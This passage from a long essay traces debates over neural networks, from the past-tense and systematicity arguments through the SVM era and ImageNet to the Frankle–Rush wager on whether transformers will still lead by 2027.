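They proposed that people remember irregular past-tense forms and make the rest with a rule that adds *d*. General habits of pronunciation then turn the *d* into a *t*, as in *walked*, or put a vowel before it, as in *sweated*. The role of memory explains why the most common verbs are irregular, since people hear their past tenses often enough to remember them. It also explains why many rarer irregular verbs belong to families of similar words, such as *cling* and *sting*, which are easier to remember than isolated exceptions.

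This account was much harder to show to be wrong than the network. Pinker and Prince conceded that no equally explicit model with rules existed, so nobody could run one on the same 72 verbs and count its mistakes. They also blamed many of the failures on networks in general, which resembles the inference people had drawn from *Perceptrons*. But a better code would deal with *banana*, and an extra input for meaning would deal with *ringed*. It was harder to say whether any network could treat all verbs alike.

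In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, McClelland and Patterson later identified three points on which the two accounts predict opposite results. If there is a rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, the rule should apply to every verb regardless of sound or meaning, and it should be possible to damage the rule without damaging memory.

Some of the evidence on the effect of sound favours the rule. People add the regular ending to an odd invented verb such as *ploamph* as readily as to *plip*, once one allows for how odd the verb itself sounds. The 1986 network's answers varied strongly with how similar a verb was to those it had been trained on. This counts against that network, but a later one might not have the same fault.

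### The systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, made a broader case against connectionism, the view that the mind works as a neural network. They began with systematicity, their term for the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but a native speaker never does.

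Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought, like language, is systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the sentences do. In a network, one unit might stand for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing about networks requires a mind with one of these units to have the other.

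Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could be systematic, since someone could build every network with both units. But they argued that a connectionist would then have to explain why minds are always systematic, and that the only known mechanism that could ensure this was a system of symbols with internal structure.

This makes the argument very hard to test. If a trained network understands both sentences, a critic can say that training happened to produce the ability and that connectionism still does not explain it. If researchers look inside and find reusable parts, the critic can say that the network is just the hardware on which a symbol system runs. *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma, in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or is no alternative to symbols. Since the critic accepts that networks can be systematic, finding one that is systematic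 is hardly evidence against the critic. A network that fails is also weak evidence, because its defenders can blame the training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also hold networks to a stricter standard than symbolic systems. In their example grammar, any noun phrase can be the subject or the object. A programmer could just as easily write a symbolic grammar with separate lists of subjects and objects, and put John on only one of them. Systematicity therefore depends on the choice of grammar as well as the use of symbols, and we still need an explanation of why minds have that kind of grammar. Fodor and Pylyshyn do cite evidence that children never treat subjects and objects as separate categories, but this only confirms that people are systematic and doesn't explain why.

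Connectionists responded with a series of models. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise that networks lack structured representations and pointed to several attempts to build them in. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the proposed models met the challenge.

*Systematicity* examined how systematic people are, which made the question easier to measure. In simulations, two common types of network generalised less well than human subjects. Tensor networks, designed to represent relations, did not have this limitation. But a critic could call a network with built-in relations an implementation of symbols, so the dilemma applied to this result too.

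### Modern networks and invented verbs

The past-tense debate resumed when engineers had better networks. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) used an encoder-decoder, in which one network reads a verb sound by sound and another writes out the past tense. This design keeps the sounds in order, so it can handle *banana*. They reported that such networks overcome most of the 1988 objections without simplifying the task, and argued that the networks behave like people when given invented verbs.

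Invented verbs are a useful test because people disagree about their past tense. A speaker who has never heard *spling* may say *splinged* or *splung*. High accuracy on real verbs is therefore not enough for a good model of human speakers, which should also favour each invented form about as much as people do.

Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, examined this claim by training the same model many times. They found that its match with human answers varied from run to run. They then treated each run as a separate participant and combined the results. The match was still not strong, and it was worse than that of an older rule-based model. This result held under other training methods and measures. They concluded that there was not enough evidence to call neural networks a good model of how people do this task, though other architectures might do better.

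This was not quite a victory for Pinker and Prince. The older model, which Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes published in 2003, learns many rules of varying reliability, including rules for irregular verbs, instead of combining a single rule for regular verbs with a memory for the rest.

English also makes the two accounts hard to separate. Its regular ending is by far the most common, so a learner who applies a rule and one who copies the majority will usually give the same answer. German plurals are a better test because no single ending has a majority. *Inflecting when there's no majority* (2020) reports limitations of encoder-decoder networks as models of German speakers.

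### SCAN and the value of practice

Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without systematicity*, turned the systematicity argument into a test with scores. Their dataset, SCAN, consists of simple commands and the actions that carry them out. The correct response to "jump twice", for instance, is JUMP JUMP. A network trains on some of the commands and then has to carry out others. What makes the test informative is how the experimenters divide the commands:

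| How they divided the commands | Result for recurrent networks |
|---|---|
| At random | Almost perfect |
| Shorter action sequences for training, longer ones for testing | Very poor |
| "Jump" only on its own in training, then in combinations | Very poor |

In the "jump" test, the network trains on "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations. A person who knew what "walk twice" meant and then learned "jump" would understand "jump twice" immediately.

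The failure does not necessarily mean that networks cannot combine words. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks had learned a bias present in their training data. "Jump" never occurred in a combination there, and a learner with no other experience has little reason to expect that it can. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) also argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

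A fairer test soon followed in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), which used new combinations of words that the networks had already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right". The networks generalised much more, but still failed where they needed to extract a general rule. Convolutional networks, a different type, did better on SCAN, yet *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) notes that their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules. Separating syntax from meaning in the architecture also improved results substantially, though by giving the network part of the structure that symbol systems have.

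In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni changed the training method. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many different tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Their network trained on a constantly changing stream of small language tasks in which the same words took on new meanings, so it had to work out the meanings from a few examples and combine them rather than memorise them. After comparing the network with people, Lake and Baroni concluded that networks can achieve human-like systematicity when training optimises them for it, and that this successfully addresses Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

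Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for a mechanism that makes systematic minds the normal outcome. This kind of training is one, so it partly answers their challenge. However, the experimenters designed the practice, and it is not obvious what would provide it in childhood. A critic could also say that the network had learned to implement a symbol system. Still, the result counts against the inference from SCAN that ordinary neural networks cannot acquire the skill.

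### Current language models

Researchers have increasingly studied which conditions enable transformers to combine what they have learned. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a test with 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, similar in form to "Barack's wife is Michelle". The model sees every fact during training, but practises two-step questions, such as where Barack's wife was born, using only 95 percent of the facts. The test consists of two-step questions that involve the remaining 5 percent. Since the model has seen those facts too, any failure comes from combining them.

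*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that success at new combinations depends on how the parts are distributed in the training data. It also examines how close a model's internal representations come to a homomorphism, in which the representation of a phrase depends consistently on the representations of its parts. The closer they come, the better the model handles new combinations, and adding a term to the training objective that rewards this closeness improves performance.

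This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a mind must have, except that here it comes in degrees and training can increase it. They would probably call such a model a partial implementation of symbols, and a connectionist could reply that nobody built the symbols in.

Commercial LLMs are harder to test than small transformers because outsiders rarely know which combinations were in the training data. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (2026) therefore evaluates the rules that a model generates instead of dividing the data into training and test sets. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) assesses what models do with phrases and how they represent them internally. Researchers still have not agreed on a test for LLMs, and *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (2026) questions whether the existing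 tasks cover the reasoning that matters.

### Which questions have answers

The question closest to being settled is whether networks can form past tenses and combine familiar words in new ways without anyone programming in the rules, and they can. Pinker and Prince were right that the 1986 network had not mastered English, but most of their objections do not apply to its successors. Their general conclusion was that connectionists could not dispense with rules in explaining language. That is a claim about human psychology, so better engineering alone cannot refute it.

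It is still unclear whether networks learn language as people do. Rumelhart and McClelland offered their network as an account of how children learn, so critics who raise the question today are not simply adding a new requirement. The best evidence on the past tense, from 2019, counted against networks but covered only one type. The 2023 meta-learning result favoured networks, but on a different task. The question matters less for predictions about AGI, since a machine could reach human ability without learning as people do.

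The amount of data a network needs matters more. A person who learns a new adjective such as "daxy" can immediately use it in any number of sentences. Lake and Baroni suggested in their first SCAN paper that networks need such large training sets partly because they lack this ability. If so, a network can make up for poor generalisation by seeing more combinations, and high scores alone will not reveal the weakness.

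How much data a model needs is easier to measure than how closely it resembles people, because experimenters can train models on different amounts of text and compare the results. The meta-learning result and the 2025 finding both suggest that the answer will depend on which data are selected as well as how much. Such tests also need a standard of comparison, and the critics of 1988 never said how many examples a network could use before its success stopped counting.

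## Neural networks against support vector machines, 1995–2012

The past-tense dispute dragged on partly because the two sides scored the same answers differently. Engineers who built machines to read handwriting all counted misread digits, but they still took about seventeen years to agree on a method. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers gave up neural networks for the support vector machine (SVM), which was easier to train and had a better theory. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the result as a second winter for neural networks. That winter ended in 2012, when a network won an image-recognition contest with far fewer errors than any earlier winner.

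### The widest margin

The SVM came from Larry Jackel's department at Bell Labs in New Jersey, where Yann LeCun was also building networks to read digits. In *Data Mining History*, Guyon recalls heated discussions with Vladimir Vapnik, who shared her office and was promoting an algorithm he had invented in Russia in the 1960s. Her husband, Bernhard Boser, programmed it in the three months before they moved to Berkeley. Guyon proposed adding the kernel trick, but Vapnik resisted at first because its inventors had belonged to a rival team at his old institute.

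Rosenblatt's learning rule stops at any boundary that separates the training examples. An SVM looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip on either side, so that a slightly unusual new example still has room to fall on the correct side. If φ(*xᵢ*) is the list of features of example *i*, and its label *yᵢ* is +1 or −1, the SVM finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot\varphi(x_i)+b)\geq 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

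The strip is 2/‖*w*‖ wide, so the smallest weights give the widest strip. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the method to classes that no boundary separates perfectly.

Training an SVM means minimising a bowl-shaped function with a single lowest point. Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings therefore get the same boundary. Neural networks lack this property, as LeCun and Vapnik agreed in a joint abstract with Bengio and colleagues, *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*. A network's error has many low points, and the one that training reaches depends on the network's random starting weights.

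A boundary that is straight in the features can be curved in the original inputs. Exclusive-or, for example, equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂, so a straight boundary can separate its two classes once the product *x*₁*x*₂ is added as a third feature. The product replaces the hidden unit that solves exclusive-or in a network, and it needs no training. But products soon become too numerous to list. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than 10²⁰ products of nine pixels. The kernel trick avoids computing them, because the SVM uses only the similarity between each pair of examples in terms of these features. For products of nine pixels, suitably scaled, that similarity is (*x*·*z*)⁹, which the computer finds by multiplying two images pixel by pixel, adding up the results and raising the total to the ninth power.

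Vapnik's theory explained why a machine with 10²⁰ features need not memorise its training data and fail on new examples. Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues define the capacity of a family of classifiers as the largest number of examples it can learn without error, whatever their labels. For straight lines in a plane, the capacity is three, because a line can split three suitably placed points in every possible way, but no set of four points allows this. For example, no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem. The theory uses capacity to set an upper limit on the expected error on new examples. A wide margin keeps capacity low even when there are enormous numbers of features.

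### Features the machine learns for itself

LeCun had no quarrel with the mathematics. His objection, as Piatetsky (2014), in *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab*, records it, was that an SVM has only two layers. A trained SVM classifies a new input *x* by the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, K(x_i,x)+b$$

where *K* is the kernel and training sets the weights α*ᵢ*. The first layer compares the input with stored training examples, and the second adds up the similarities. LeCun called this glorified template matching. Nothing in it learns what to look for in an image.

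His own convolutional networks learn small filters and apply each one at every position, so a filter that detects a stroke in one corner also detects it in the others. Later layers combine strokes into larger shapes. But a kernel that compares images pixel by pixel may give a low similarity score to a digit and the same digit moved a few pixels.

Supporters of kernels could reply that an SVM can approximate any function. In *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) answered that this does not show how large the machine has to be. He used parity as an example. A deep circuit can compute the parity of 30 inputs with 29 exclusive-or gates, while a standard two-layer circuit needs 2²⁹ terms, or about 537 million.

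Vapnik worried that networks had no comparably good way to control capacity. LeCun pointed out that they did have generalisation bounds. But a network's capacity tends to grow with its number of weights, so these bounds guaranteed little about large networks. LeCun considered this less important than whether a machine could compute a complicated function efficiently.

### Two bets

In 1995, Jackel and Vapnik made two bets on part of this argument. Lecture slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, include an image of the document recording them. By Geoffrey Hinton's account, Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory, with conditions and bounds, of why large networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they would not, and added that he would win anyway if he was the one who found it. Vapnik also bet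 Jackel that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. According to darktonystark, in *Support Vector Machines*, LeCun witnessed this second bet.

Hinton judges that both men were wrong, so Jackel lost the bet on theory and Vapnik lost the bet on use. The first result is somewhat debatable, because in the later 1990s theorists proved bounds that depended on the size of a network's weights instead of their number, which might explain why large networks generalise. Whether this counts as understanding depends on how strictly one defines the term. But in 2017 LeCun, the best-known advocate of networks at Bell Labs, conceded in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that theory had still not caught up with practice.

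The second result is clear, because one user is enough to disprove a claim that "nobody" would use a method. Around 2000, a system built on LeCun's networks was reading 10 to 20 percent of all cheques in the United States, and Microsoft researchers published new results with neural networks in 2003.

Neither outcome was much evidence about which method had the better future. Jackel lost the bet about theory, but networks kept working without a theory. Vapnik lost because some people were still using networks in 2005. That would probably have been true even if networks had been a dead end, because banks are slow to replace machines that work. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. If the two men had bet instead on which method most machine-learning researchers would prefer in 2005, Vapnik would probably have won, and the result would have favored the wrong method.

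### Handwritten digits

Researchers from both camps had already compared methods directly. According to Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996*, Jackel's department had curated thousands of digits from the US Postal Service to train and test networks. In 1995 LeCun, Jackel and Vapnik, with others, published *Learning Algorithms For Classification*, a comparison of methods on handwritten digits.

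The standard test became MNIST, which has 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, set their own results beside earlier ones. All of the following methods trained on distorted copies of the digits as well as the originals:

| Method | Distortion | Test error |
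|---|---|---|
| SVM | Affine | 1.4% |
| LeNet-5, a convolutional network by LeCun and colleagues | Affine | 0.8% |
| LeNet-4, several networks combined | Affine | 0.7% |
| "Virtual" SVM | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | Affine | 0.6% |
| Simard and colleagues' convolutional network | Elastic | 0.4% |

Affine distortions shift, rotate or skew a digit. Elastic ones bend it, as an unsteady hand might.

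With affine distortions in the training data, the best SVM and the best network tied. LeCun's 2007 slides list the virtual SVM's error as 0.8 percent instead, a difference of only 20 digits in 10,000. Changing the training data had a larger effect. The error of an ordinary two-layer network fell from 1.6 percent without distortions to 1.1 percent with affine ones and 0.7 percent with elastic ones. Both camps could expect to do well on small, centred digits, and both did, so the test could hardly distinguish between them.

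A harder test, reported in LeCun's slides, did separate the two methods. It used 291,600 images of objects for training and 58,320 for testing, with varied positions and cluttered backgrounds. An SVM misclassified 43.3 percent of the test images, while a convolutional network given two views of each object misclassified 7.8 percent. When LeCun's team removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the features produced by the remaining layers, the error fell to 5.9 percent. So the SVM was good at drawing boundaries but needed better features than raw pixels.

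The comparison still left room for doubt. With only one viewpoint, the network's error was 20.8 percent. A supporter of SVMs could also object that vision researchers were free to give SVMs hand-designed features instead of raw pixels.

### Out of fashion

By 2000, few people were interested in neural networks. Simard and colleagues report that, according to the organisers of that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS), one of the field's main meetings, having "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance, while having "support vector machines" was positively correlated. This is good evidence that neural networks were out of fashion, but weaker evidence that reviewers were prejudiced against them, since the better researchers may have moved to the newer topic.

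LeCun told Mitchell on the podcast series *Machine Learning* that neural networks already performed well and that people dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. He has compared this preference for theory to looking for lost keys under a street light. In his slides, Hinton is more critical of the networks of the 1990s. He lists the popular explanation, that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers except in convolutional networks. He thinks the real reasons were that computers were thousands of times too slow, labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small, and deep networks were too small and their initial weights badly chosen.

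Deep networks were hard to train because backpropagation multiplies the correction signal at each hidden layer by *h*(1 − *h*), which is never more than ¼. After ten layers, these factors alone shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the earliest layers barely learn unless large weights compensate. Researchers who switched to SVMs because deep networks would not train were responding to a real problem. LeCun has a stronger case about convolutional networks, which had already matched SVMs on digit recognition.

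Neural networks still won some contests. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) says that SVMs and other non-neural methods dominated many commercial applications around 2000, but that a group of neural networks won a NIPS contest with a secret test set in 2003. That win did not bring the field back to neural networks.

In about 2003, Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio began trying to revive interest in neural networks. They later adopted the name "deep learning", partly because people mocked "neural nets". When NIPS turned down their workshop in 2007, they held it anyway and hundreds of people came. LeCun recalls submitting a paper to the 2012 meeting of CVPR, the main computer-vision conference, that reported state-of-the-art results from a convolutional network fifty times faster than its nearest competitor. All three reviews were very negative, and one reviewer asked why anyone would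 learn features that they could build in by hand.

### ImageNet

The test that changed people's minds came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher outside the dispute. She wanted a dataset covering nearly every kind of object and was hardly thinking about neural networks. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how her team collected 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories and had three online workers look at each one. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far.

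In 2010 Li's team started an annual contest with 1.4 million of the images and 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on the same labelled images, then submitted the programs' guesses for test images whose labels the organisers kept secret. The usual measure, top-5 accuracy, is the share of images for which one of a program's five guesses is right.

SVMs won in 2010 and 2011, with little improvement between the two years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, which cut the error rate from the 2011 winner's 25 percent or so to about 15 percent. Krizhevsky presented the result to a packed room in Florence that October, and afterwards LeCun stood up and called it proof.

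According to LeCun, in 2012 the computer-vision conference CVPR would not accept a paper that used neural networks, and by 2014 it would not accept one without them. He is exaggerating, but Mitchell, also a machine-learning researcher, likewise remembers the conference switching to neural networks within a year or two.

ImageNet persuaded people whom earlier results had not, for three reasons. Its designers had no stake in neural networks, so nobody could accuse them of choosing a task to suit the winner. SVM researchers had already competed for two years with features of their own choosing, so the objection to LeCun's object test did not apply. The gain was also far too big to attribute to luck or tuning. Someone who thought SVMs were close to the best possible method would have expected another small improvement in 2012 and given a ten-point jump a very low probability. Someone who shared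 Hinton's diagnosis, that networks had lacked only data and computing power, would have found the jump much less surprising. The likelihood ratio was therefore large, even though neither side had written down a prediction.

### What had changed since the 1990s

The architecture had changed very little. LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 and AlexNet were both convolutional networks trained by backpropagation. LeCun's had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million.

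The thousandfold increase in size depended on the data and on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that were designed for video games and do many small calculations at once. Krizhevsky and Sutskever trained the network on two GPUs, hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. Nvidia had made its GPUs usable for such work only in 2006. The contest had 1.4 million images, more than 20 times as many as MNIST's training set, and they were much more varied.

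Training methods also improved. Units that output max(0, *z*) replaced those that used a smooth curve. The new units have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, so the correction signal no longer has to shrink at every layer. Dropout randomly switches units off during training to discourage memorisation. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were right about neural networks, but they thought each layer had to be trained on unlabelled data before using backpropagation, and they spent years on this approach. LeCun now says that this step turned out to be unnecessary.

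In 1995 a defender of neural networks could have said that they would work if they were a thousand times larger. This was roughly true, though it would have sounded like an excuse. SVMs could not benefit from scale in the same way, because the kernel compares pairs of examples. The MNIST training set has about 1.8 billion pairs, and a set of 1.4 million images has nearly a trillion. Practical programs skip many of the comparisons, but the computation still tends to grow much faster than the data.

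Vapnik kept his core view. KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015) reports that he acknowledged deep learning's impressive performance but thought it smacked of brute force. ImageNet results could not refute this objection, because they measured accuracy and his complaint was about understanding. They also could not establish LeCun's broadest claim, made in *End-to-End Learning* in 2008, that SVMs and other shallow methods "won't take us there", meaning to machine intelligence. This is an insufficiency claim without a date, much like the one he later made about language models.

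SVMs also remain useful for the problems they originally suited. In his slides, Hinton recommends trying one when the data are noisy and have fewer than about a hundred dimensions, where the main difficulty is to avoid mistaking noise for a pattern. The engineer who writes as darktonystark still uses an SVM by reflex for small sets of labelled data, and can get one working quickly.

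## The wager on the transformer that falls due on 1 January 2027

Like the support vector machine, the transformer compares things in pairs, in its case the tokens of its input, so long inputs take a lot of computation. Researchers have proposed many designs that need less computation since Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and in 2022 Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether one of them would displace it by 1 January 2027. Like the bets of 1995, theirs has a fixed date and a short proposition, but it could still be hard to judge because people disagree about which models are transformers and the leading laboratories publish little about their designs.

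### How attention works and what it costs

Rush bet against one part of the transformer, self-attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what kind of information would help at this point in the text, the key describes what kind of information the token can supply, and the value is that information. For example, after "the dogs that chased the cat", the model has to find "dogs" again to choose "were" over "was".

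If token *t* has query *qₜ*, and each token *s* up to that point has key *kₛ* and value *vₛ*, the output is

$$o_t=\frac{\sum_{s\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s}\,v_s}{\sum_{s\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s}}$$

leaving out a scaling factor. The product *qₜ*·*kₛ* is large when the query and the key match, so matching tokens get most of the weight. The bottom line makes the weights add up to 1.

The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two, and so on, so *n* tokens need *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. This growth is called quadratic because a text 100 times longer needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. The writer Gwern blamed it for the fact that early transformers couldn't take in whole books. It also forced engineers to feed in text as chunks instead of single letters, which Gwern thinks is why GPT-3 was bad at rhyming.

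Besides comparing tokens, every layer multiplies each token by large tables of weights, most of them in a feedforward network that handles tokens one at a time. In a standard layer of width *d*, this takes about 12*d*² multiplications per token. Attention's comparisons and weighted sums take about *nd* per token on average in a text of *n* tokens, so the two are equal when *n* = 12*d*, or about 49,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. At that width, the comparisons and sums add only about 4 percent to the layer's computation for a text of 2,000 tokens, but they make up most of it for texts longer than about 49,000.

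### Running summaries in place of comparisons

Linear attention removes the quadratic cost by changing how the model measures a match. It replaces the exponential with φ(*qₜ*)·φ(*kₛ*), where φ turns a list of numbers into a list of features. The query then factors out of the sum:

$$\sum_{s\le t}\big(\varphi(q_t)\cdot\varphi(k_s)\big)\,v_s = S_t\,\varphi(q_t),\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_t\,\varphi(k_t)^{\top}$$

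With linear attention, the model keeps one table, *Sₜ*, adds each new token to it, and looks up the answer there, so it no longer has to revisit earlier tokens. This is the kernel trick in reverse, since linear attention computes the features explicitly so that it can add them up once.

The savings in memory are also large. If φ(*k*) and *v* each have 128 numbers, the table has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers for every token, so after 64 tokens it needs more memory than the table. After 100,000 tokens it stores 25.6 million numbers.

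State-space models reach a similar design from a different starting point, the equations that engineers use for signals and control systems. In simple form, the model keeps a hidden state *h* and updates it with each input *x*:

$$h_t=A\,h_{t-1}+B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

If *A* leaves the old state unchanged, this is the same kind of running sum as in linear attention. Hazy Research's *The Safari of Deep Signal Processing* (2023) notes the resemblance in describing AFT ("attention free transformer"), an early substitute for attention in which a token's weight does not depend on the query. AFT was faster than full attention, but its quality was worse. Its name raises the same problem that Frankle and Rush later had with their definition.

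Mamba, the best-known state-space model, lets the update depend on the current token, so the model can keep a name and discard a filler word. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* says that none of Mamba's three main ingredients was new. Linear attention already had a large state, older recurrent networks had gates that controlled what to remember, and earlier work had found ways to train on all the tokens in parallel. Mamba combined them and managed the chip's memory carefully enough to run fast.

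A recurrent model's state is a summary of fixed size, so it has to leave things out. If a phone number appears early in a long document, a transformer still has its keys and values at the end, but a recurrent model has the number only if its state has kept it. *Olmo Hybrid*, a paper from the Allen Institute for AI, says that transformers cannot robustly represent state tracking, such as following a ball under a cup through a long series of swaps, and gives this as a reason for adding recurrence. Some recurrent layers can represent it, so a hybrid model uses layers of both kinds.

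### Why each man took his side

Frankle bet that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks, and Rush bet that it would not. Frankle was chief scientist of MosaicML, which helped other firms train models. Rush was a professor at Cornell Tech who also worked at Hugging Face, a company known for its Transformers software library. Manifold's prediction market on the wager, *Is attention all you need?*, repeats the proposition but gives no stake, definition or judge. One trader there complained that the wager's own website had no details either.

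Rush explained his side on Stanford's CS224U podcast in October 2022 (*Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*). While preparing a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, he had concluded that nothing important had changed in their core. The progress had come from data and training, and code from 2017 would still look familiar. He wondered whether that would be true after another five years. S4, an early state-space model, was doing well on some tasks, and he wanted to believe that someone like its co-creator Albert Gu, in a lab with a fairly small budget, could come up with something radically new.

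He already expected to lose. He said that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid risky changes even if a better architecture exists. Chip designers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes it even harder for other architectures to catch up.

Frankle pointed out on Gradient Dissent's *Jonathan Frankle* that convolutional and recurrent networks had lasted a long time, because good new designs are hard to find. He also argued that attention took little compute next to the feedforward layers of a very large model, so there was little reason to replace it. His company, MosaicML, had chosen ordinary quadratic attention for its own model, MPT. He told the podcast Latent Space in May 2023 that his team had been disappointed many times when it rebuilt methods from papers, and that he couldn't wait to collect from Rush.

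The evidence at the time favored Frankle. The abstract of Rush's NYU talk *Pretraining without Attention* (2023) acknowledged that earlier attempts to drop attention had either lost accuracy or needed some attention layers added back. At the end of that year, Interconnects' *State-space LLMs* called the new models extremely promising but not ready to compete with the largest transformers. Rush continued to work on them and lectured on them in 2023 and 2024.

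### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters on two websites have also predicted the outcome, and their forecasts differ widely. On Metaculus, which pools individual forecasts, will_aldred and elifland asked in May 2024 whether transformers would lead on most language benchmarks (*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*). On Manifold, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

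| Date | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 72% | |
| February 2025 | 90% | |
| August 2025 | 92% | 56% |
| October–November 2025 | 98% | |
| April 2026 | | 64% |

The two figures from August 2025, three days apart, imply odds of more than eleven to one on Metaculus but only about five to four on Manifold.

Wording alone cannot explain this. Manifold uses Frankle and Rush's term, "Transformer-like", while the Metaculus title uses the narrower "transformer models", so Manifold's probability should be higher. Forecasters on Metaculus also do not seem very sensitive to such differences. A 2020 Metaculus question, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, used a looser term and had an earlier deadline, December 2025, so its probability should have been higher than that of the question about 2027. But in August 2025 it stood at 90 percent, which was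 slightly lower.

Another possibility is that Manifold's traders feared a ruling against hybrids. One of them asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba layers, and got a vague reply. Suppose the true chance of a yes was 92 percent if hybrids count. To arrive at 56 percent, traders would have to see a 36 percent chance that a hybrid would take the lead and then not count. They would get that figure if they saw a 60 percent chance of a hybrid taking the lead and a 60 percent chance that a leading hybrid wouldn't count. Both numbers seem too high, especially the chance of a hybrid taking the lead, given how cautious Rush thought the large companies were.

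Still, definitions do seem to affect forecasts. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, hybrids do not end the transformer's dominance. In February 2026 its traders put the chance that the transformer would stay dominant at 84 percent. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* requires multi-head self-attention for a yes and is resolved by its author's judgement. In September 2025 its traders put the chance of a yes at only 63 percent. The comparison is rough because the markets had five and ten traders respectively and cover different tasks.

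Metaculus also had few participants. Its forecast rose from 72 to 98 percent as the number of forecasters grew from 13 to 19, so a handful of people could have caused much of the increase. But the small number of forecasters does not explain the gap with Manifold, which had about 126 traders in August 2025. When the Metaculus forecast was 90 percent, the site displayed a range of 80 to 96.5 percent around it, and even the low end was far above Manifold's price.

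The other possible explanation is that Manifold uses play money. A trader who buys at 64 percent and is right makes a 56 percent profit in under nine months. In a large market with real money, people who believed the chance was 98 percent would keep buying until the price rose. They have little reason to bother on Manifold, where trading in this market has totaled about 25,000 units of play money over several years. Both the low stakes and uncertainty about the rules probably keep the price down. The Metaculus figure is the better guide to the chance that transformers still lead, though 98 percent seems too confident when nobody has settled what counts as a transformer.

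### Which models count as "Transformer-like"

Frankle and Rush knew that it was unclear what would count as a transformer. When the CS224U interviewer, Chris Potts, asked whether Rush would lose to any model with dot-product attention, Rush said they would have to figure it out. He was also unsure about diffusion models, which start from noise and refine it step by step. Diffusion is a way of training and generating, and an engineer can build a diffusion model out of transformer blocks. On Latent Space, Frankle's colleague said that much of the bet depended on what counts as attention, and wondered who would win if a model replaced the multiplication of queries and keys with something similar. Frankle replied that even a plain feedforward network could count as a transformer with very simple attention, so Rush should be generous.

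Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only some of the sub-networks work on any given token. A trader on Manifold reported asking Rush about these models, and said Rush would count them if the experts were transformers. This matters because Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, puts their share of the frontier models released in 2025 at over 60 percent.

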